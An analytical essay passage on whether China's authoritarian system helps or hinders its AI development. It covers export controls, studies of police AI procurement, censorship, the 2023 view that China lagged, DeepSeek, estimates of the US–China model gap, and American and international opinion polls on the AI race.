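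The commission had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The Biden administration went further. In September 2022 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a conference held by Schmidt's new think tank that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Officials expected the controls to hold back China's supercomputers, weapons development and surveillance, but they also expected the effect to fade if other countries didn't join in. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the chipmaking equipment, adopted restrictions of their own in 2023. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) warned that controls on tools and components could be costly for American and allied companies and might slow the progress of chips worldwide.

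The rules have changed often since. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for connection speed, which put the A800 off limits, and in December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips use. The Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, in April 2025 and let sales resume that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) warned that Chinese users could get around the rules by renting advanced chips abroad through cloud computing.

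If Chinese AI fell behind because the United States withheld chips, we can't conclude from that whether authoritarian rule helps or hinders AI, because a democratic China under the same controls would have had the same shortage. The controls may themselves have been a result of China's political system, since the commissioners had said that this system was what made Chinese progress threatening. Provoking such controls may be a real disadvantage of dictatorship, but it comes from how other governments react and doesn't show that an authoritarian state is bad at developing or deploying AI. The crackdown is better evidence on that question, because the Chinese government imposed it on its own companies. However, the controls arrived just as the crackdown was winding down, which makes their effects hard to separate.

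### What police contracts did for AI companies

The strongest evidence for an authoritarian advantage came out while opinion was turning. Beraja and colleagues circulated *AI-tocracy* as a working paper in 2021 and published it in 2023. They took the 9,267 episodes of unrest from a database of world news and collected 2,997,105 Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts between these companies and the police or other security agencies.

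Police may buy more AI in places where they already expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police can't influence. They used a statistical procedure to select the weather conditions, notably thunder, that best predicted whether unrest would break out in a given place, particularly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. If police buy more AI after unrest that the weather made more likely, the unrest is probably the reason.

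One standard deviation more unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more police purchases of AI in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 with the weather method. The AI also seems to have reduced unrest. Where the police had a stock of AI one standard deviation larger, weather that favoured unrest raised it by about a quarter less. With a larger stock of both AI and cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and in two of the four versions it is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

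The result on innovation matters most for the authoritarian advantage. In the two years after its first contract from police in a restless area, a company released about ten extra products, about five of them for commercial customers. Companies whose first contract came from a different public body in a similarly restless area mostly gained less, which suggests that police work provided more than money and connections. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer. The tripling in exports started from almost nothing: the researchers found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies.

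The study covers only facial recognition, so it cannot show whether the boom there drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. Its contract data end in 2019, before the crackdown and before large language models became important. The study acknowledges that the risk of expropriation could cancel out the benefit it found, but without contracts from after Ant's halted listing, it cannot show whether the crackdown had that effect.

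### Can AI mislead a dictator?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) took issue with the whole debate in *Spirals of Delusion*, a Foreign Affairs article. They argued that AI could seriously weaken autocratic governments by reinforcing those governments' illusions. They opened the article with the familiar argument, citing Lee, that China seems destined to win if data is the key resource.

A machine learning system improves when someone finds its mistakes and feeds back corrections. In a democracy, voters, courts and journalists do some of this work. Under a dictatorship, people hide their opinions, officials report false figures and censors delete complaints. A system trained on such records will tend to reproduce what the government already believes and make it look like objective measurement. The leaders act on it, nobody dares to object, and the next round of data seems to prove them right.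 Democracies have biased systems too, but Farrell and colleagues thought that autocratic leaders would find the bias much harder to see.

Farrell and his co-authors argue from how these systems and governments work, without measurements to compare with those in *AI-tocracy*. Their argument is mainly about how well autocrats use AI, so China could build excellent models and still govern badly with them. But it conflicts with one of Hwang's three reasons for an authoritarian advantage, that deploying a system without public consent would produce useful data for improving it. If Farrell and his co-authors are right, that data will often lack the complaints that would show where the system fails.

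For facial recognition the problem is small, because a camera can identify a protester without anyone knowing what the protester thinks. But the success that Beraja and colleagues measured might leave a government less informed. They mention research suggesting that news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what local officials would rather hide. If police use AI to prevent the protests, Beijing loses that source of information.

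## 2023 to 2024: the view that China lagged, and its reversal

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the export controls. By February, Western commentators who had wondered when China would overtake the United States were asking why it had fallen behind. One was the New York Times columnist Li Yuan, whose column of 17 February 2023 was titled *Why China Didn’t Invent ChatGPT*. She wrote that China had been close to challenging American dominance in AI a few years earlier, because it had plenty of data, eager entrepreneurs, skilled scientists and supportive policies, but that it was now a different country and lagged far behind. Kai-Fu Lee had based his 2018 forecast on the same four strengths.

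Other journalists gave similar accounts. In *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, Matsakis (2023) described Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba rushing to announce chatbots when the industry had only just begun to recover from the crackdown. By August, Fortune (2023) presented the idea that China's population and personal data gave it an inherent advantage as a belief from before ChatGPT.

Chinese researchers were asking the same question. Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Jiang quoted in the South China Morning Post, mentioned the need for visionary leaders, first-rate teams and a lot of money. He also thought OpenAI owed much of its success to its 2019 decision to stop being a pure non-profit and offer investors a capped return. He didn't blame the Communist Party, but that means little, because a scientist at a state institute could hardly have done so in public.

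### The censorship argument

In late 2019, Lee lectured to a Yale class on China taught by Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia. The students were enthralled by Lee's argument that China's lead in implementation would soon matter more than America's lead in discovery. In the spring of 2023, Roach wrote in *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* that Lee had left out large language models.

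Roach argued that censorship leaves Chinese developers with less text on which to train language models. He cited the American organisation Freedom House, which gave China the lowest score for internet freedom among 70 countries in 2022. China got two points out of 35 for limits on content, against an average of 20. He expected new rules to make the problem worse, as a draft of 11 April 2023 required AI-generated content to "embody core socialist values". China's older censorship system can block a list of forbidden words, but a chatbot keeps composing new sentences, and censors have to deal with each one.

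The Freedom House score is a poor measure of the text available to AI developers, because it mostly reflects what citizens can read and publish. A company can train a model on text that its customers will never see, and the leading Chinese dataset of the period included some English. Roach also cited a finding that ChatGPT produced more false information in Chinese than in English. This suggests that good Chinese text is scarce, and censorship may be part of the reason. But because ChatGPT is an American product, the finding doesn't show that Chinese companies are less able to deal with the scarcity. Censorship is a more direct problem for a chatbot's answers.

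### *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, was the fullest statement of the 2023 view. It appeared in Foreign Affairs that June, when Toner worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. According to CSET's summary, the article was a response to fears that regulating American AI would let China take the lead. In May, Sam Altman had told the Senate that one danger of regulation was that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The same month, Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had called America's position "relatively precarious".

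Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was well behind in large language models, by at least two or three years in the opinion of unnamed Chinese researchers they had spoken to. In an interview published the same month, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match OpenAI's GPT-3. His figure comes from test results, but it covers only one generation of models.

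They also thought Western observers were too easily impressed. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and Forbes praised it as "bigger, stronger, faster AI". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and adding more helps little without more data and compute. WuDao 2.0 also combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the total, and its developers had posed test questions in a way that made it look better. Ding added in the interview that the developers had not published a paper or given outside programmers a way to use the model.

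In 2023, Baidu launched Ernie Bot, which it presented as China's answer to ChatGPT. The launch event showed only recorded examples, and users found that the bot made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation. These criticisms of the product were fair, but a rushed first version was weak evidence of what Chinese companies could build two years later.

The article compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. They mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research. In one case, the Beijing Academy published a long survey of the field, and within weeks a Google researcher found that large parts of it were plagiarised. But riding in a slipstream also saves energy, so a follower can stay close for as long as the leader keeps going.

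Chinese companies depended on American hardware too. Ding and Xiao had found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese chips. Chinese laboratories could still legally rent advanced chips from American cloud companies, but could not be sure this would last.

The last group of arguments concerned censorship and regulation. Users can raise any subject with a chatbot, and developers have only crude ways to keep it from discussing some of them. The head of a Chinese company joked to Xiao that language models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Chinese companies therefore had to be cautious, and Ernie Bot gave canned answers to questions about Xi Jinping. Since January 2023 they had also had to "dispel rumors" that their products spread. The April draft went further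 and would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data, which is very difficult when the data is billions of words from the web.

### Which causes were political

Censorship, the chatbot rules and the crackdown clearly come from China's political system. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought the crackdown and a weak economy were driving start-ups abroad. The chip shortage had other causes, mainly the backwardness of Chinese chip factories and, from October 2022, the American controls.

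In his interview, Ding gives two more causes that have little to do with politics. The first is that Alibaba's and Tencent's laboratories had to meet targets for making money, while OpenAI and DeepMind could spend years on research with no obvious product. Chinese companies invested heavily in large language models only after GPT-3 had shown that the approach worked. The second is that they lacked a method that helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it toward the ones they prefer. Ding found nothing like this method in the 26 Chinese models he reviewed.

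The chatbot rules and the export controls also came too late to have caused the lag behind GPT-3. The Chinese models that Ding and Xiao studied date from 2020 to 2022, before the rules and mostly before the controls. General censorship is much older, and fear of it may have discouraged companies from building chatbots, but the Foreign Affairs article does not measure that effect.

The April draft rules were one of the weaker parts of the case that China would stay behind. Ding expected the government to soften them, and he notes in a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, that it did relax some provisions. Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023.

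Altman and Wang could have accepted nearly all of this, because their arguments required only that China could catch up if America slowed down. The article answered the point about regulation well, noting that Chinese companies already worked under much stricter rules than American ones. It gave less reassurance to anyone who worried that a two-year lead was short, and it conceded that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

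### Ding's argument about diffusion

Lee had said that Americans would probably make the next breakthrough and that China would be better at applying it. He could still have been right about the second part, but Ding disputed it in his Senate testimony of September 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. Ding argued that economic power depends less on who invents a technology than on diffusion, its spread through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century the United States invented relatively little but was very good at applying European advances in its industry. The Soviet Union after 1945 had excellent scientists but struggled to get their work into factories.

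Ding thought China was closer to the Soviet case. He took the Global Innovation Index for 2020, which ranks countries on many indicators, and separated the ones that reflect invention, such as the research spending of the three biggest companies, from the ones that reflect diffusion, such as links between companies and universities. He also gave figures on digital technology and on training:

| Indicator | China | United States |
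|---|---|---|
| Average world rank for innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank for diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of digital technology | 83 | 16 |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 |

More than 85 percent of American companies used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese share. Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt industrial robots and software. Mobile payments are the famous counterexample, and Lee and Allison had both used them as evidence of Chinese strength. Ding explained that paying by phone spread quickly because China lacked credit cards to displace and because customers needed no special skills. A factory that wants to use AI, by contrast, needs engineers who can adapt a model to its machines.

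Some of China's weakness in diffusion has political causes. Internet censorship and rules on where companies must store data made cloud services harder for small businesses to use. The government can order more research spending, but it has had less success with ordinary technical education. Still, a middle-income country would usually rank below the United States on measures like these whatever its form of government. The figures also describe technologies from before ChatGPT, and Ding later reported that few people anywhere used AI intensively. In a survey from April 2024, only 7 percent of Americans and 1 percent of Japanese used ChatGPT every day. His evidence is a strong reason to doubt that China had already won the age of implementation, but it can't show which country will use language models best.

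### Schmidt changes his mind twice

Eric Schmidt had spent years warning that China would catch up in AI, but in October 2023 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was leading. In May 2024 he told Bloomberg television that it was ahead by "two or three years probably", which in his world was "an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). He thought that a shortage of chips was holding China back, and that China was ready to win if it could get them.

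Six months later Schmidt was back at Harvard, with Graham Allison as moderator, and now said that the United States was falling behind. The Harvard Crimson reported three reasons:

- China had more electric power for training models.
- Its government subsidised key industries and deliberately invested too much in them, "something we in America don't do".
- It had got around the chip controls. Schmidt said that he and others had expected to hold China back by restricting hardware, and that this "worked for a while". Chinese companies now built powerful chips of their own and seemed to have put together enough of them.

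China's power supply and subsidies can't have changed much in six months, so they don't explain why Schmidt changed his mind. Chips might explain it, although China's leading chipmaker was still years behind TSMC. Of his three reasons, subsidies come closest to an authoritarian advantage. But democracies subsidise industries too, and Schmidt's own commission had asked for public money to revive American chipmaking.

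His two estimates in 2024, that China was two years behind and that it was ahead, were probably both wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4o six days after the May interview. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched it in December with V3, which scored 94.1 on a combination of four tests to GPT-4o's 95.5. China was therefore some months behind in 2024.

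### DeepSeek and the gap since then

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, an approach OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier. Commentators soon argued about who deserved the credit.

The World Economic Forum (2025) gave the state much of the credit for China's progress in AI. It said that the 2017 plan made AI a national priority, provinces and cities followed with their own plans, state-backed funds invested generously, and regulators gave start-ups room to experiment. Others stressed that DeepSeek was a private laboratory. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for the research.

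The second account fits DeepSeek better. Government plans show that officials wanted something like DeepSeek, but not that they brought it about. DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund, so it did not face the commercial targets that Ding had blamed for Alibaba's and Tencent's caution. The state probably helped indirectly, mainly through the universities that trained DeepSeek's engineers, and it did not interfere. The Forum also credits technical ideas that saved compute, such as a design that uses only part of the model for each word.

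DeepSeek's success also weakens the censorship argument. Its chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests, yet the model behind it is very good at mathematics and programming. Censorship made the product worse on political subjects but did not leave its developers far behind the frontier. Dependence on American chips was a more lasting problem, since DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia hardware.

Estimates of the gap since then usually compare the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American:

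- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. It later stood at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.
- Epoch AI (2026), a research group, put the average since January 2026 at four months. On its index of model capability the difference averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

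Developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to questions that are already online. The difference between public and private tests is therefore a reason to be cautious and to doubt headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026), from an article on Stanford University's annual AI Index. Comparing open and closed models is also only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and American laboratories don't release everything they have.

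Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China trailed in 2023, but their description of the gap as "years, not months" was out of date about a year and a half later. Ding's prediction to the Senate that the American lead would last has been correct so far, though the lead is much smaller than the three described.

### What the public thought

The public's view of the race doesn't seem to have followed the experts'. In May 2018, Brookings, an American think tank, asked 1,535 internet users which country led in AI, and Japan came second, ahead of China (Brookings 2018). For *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, instead asked each American respondent to rate the AI research of only one country, either the United States or China.

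The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2023) polled 2,506 adults in October and November 2023, when most experts thought China was behind in AI. Slightly more respondents said China had the advantage in AI than said the United States did, according to Fox News' *New Reagan National Defense survey shows Americans concerned about China*.

Two polls reported in June 2026 gave opposite results. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans put China ahead by three to one. A poll by the London consultancy Public First, described in Chen's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026), found that Americans put the United States ahead by two to one.

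| Poll of Americans | What it asked | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, May 2018 | Which country leads now | 15% | 21% |
| Brookings, May 2018 | Which will lead in ten years | 20% | 21% |
| GovAI, January 2019 | Whether one country's AI research is above average or the best | 52% | 46% |
| Reagan Institute, late 2023 | Which has the advantage in AI | 29% | 26% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Which is more advanced in developing AI | 36% | 12% |
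| Public First, June 2026 | Which is ahead in AI | 24% | 51% |

The answer options explain part of the conflict between the two polls. Pew let people say that the countries were equally advanced (18 percent) or that they weren't sure (33 percent), so about half of its respondents picked neither country. In Public First's poll, three quarters of Americans picked a country. People who choose without a firm opinion may well favour their own country.

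Taking away the neutral answers can't be the whole explanation, because that should have raised China's share as well, but it was 12 points lower in Public First's poll than in Pew's. The two polls' questions may also have brought different things to mind. Pew asked who was more advanced in "developing" AI, while press accounts of Public First's poll mention capability and innovation, which might make Americans think of ChatGPT. Differences in how the pollsters found their respondents could matter too.

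Public First found much more belief in a Chinese lead outside the United States. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them respondents most often said China was ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* called this a clear majority in each. But Chen gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as at least 40 percent, so in some countries those respondents may have been only the largest group. Many who thought China was winning did not trust it. Net trust, the share who trusted minus the share who distrusted, was plus 16 for American models and minus 8 for Chinese models.

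No two of these polls of Americans used the same question, so they can't measure how far opinion moved between 2018 and 2026. They do give some evidence that the experts' change of mind in 2023 never spread to the wider public, since a year after ChatGPT's release Americans were still about evenly split on which country was ahead.
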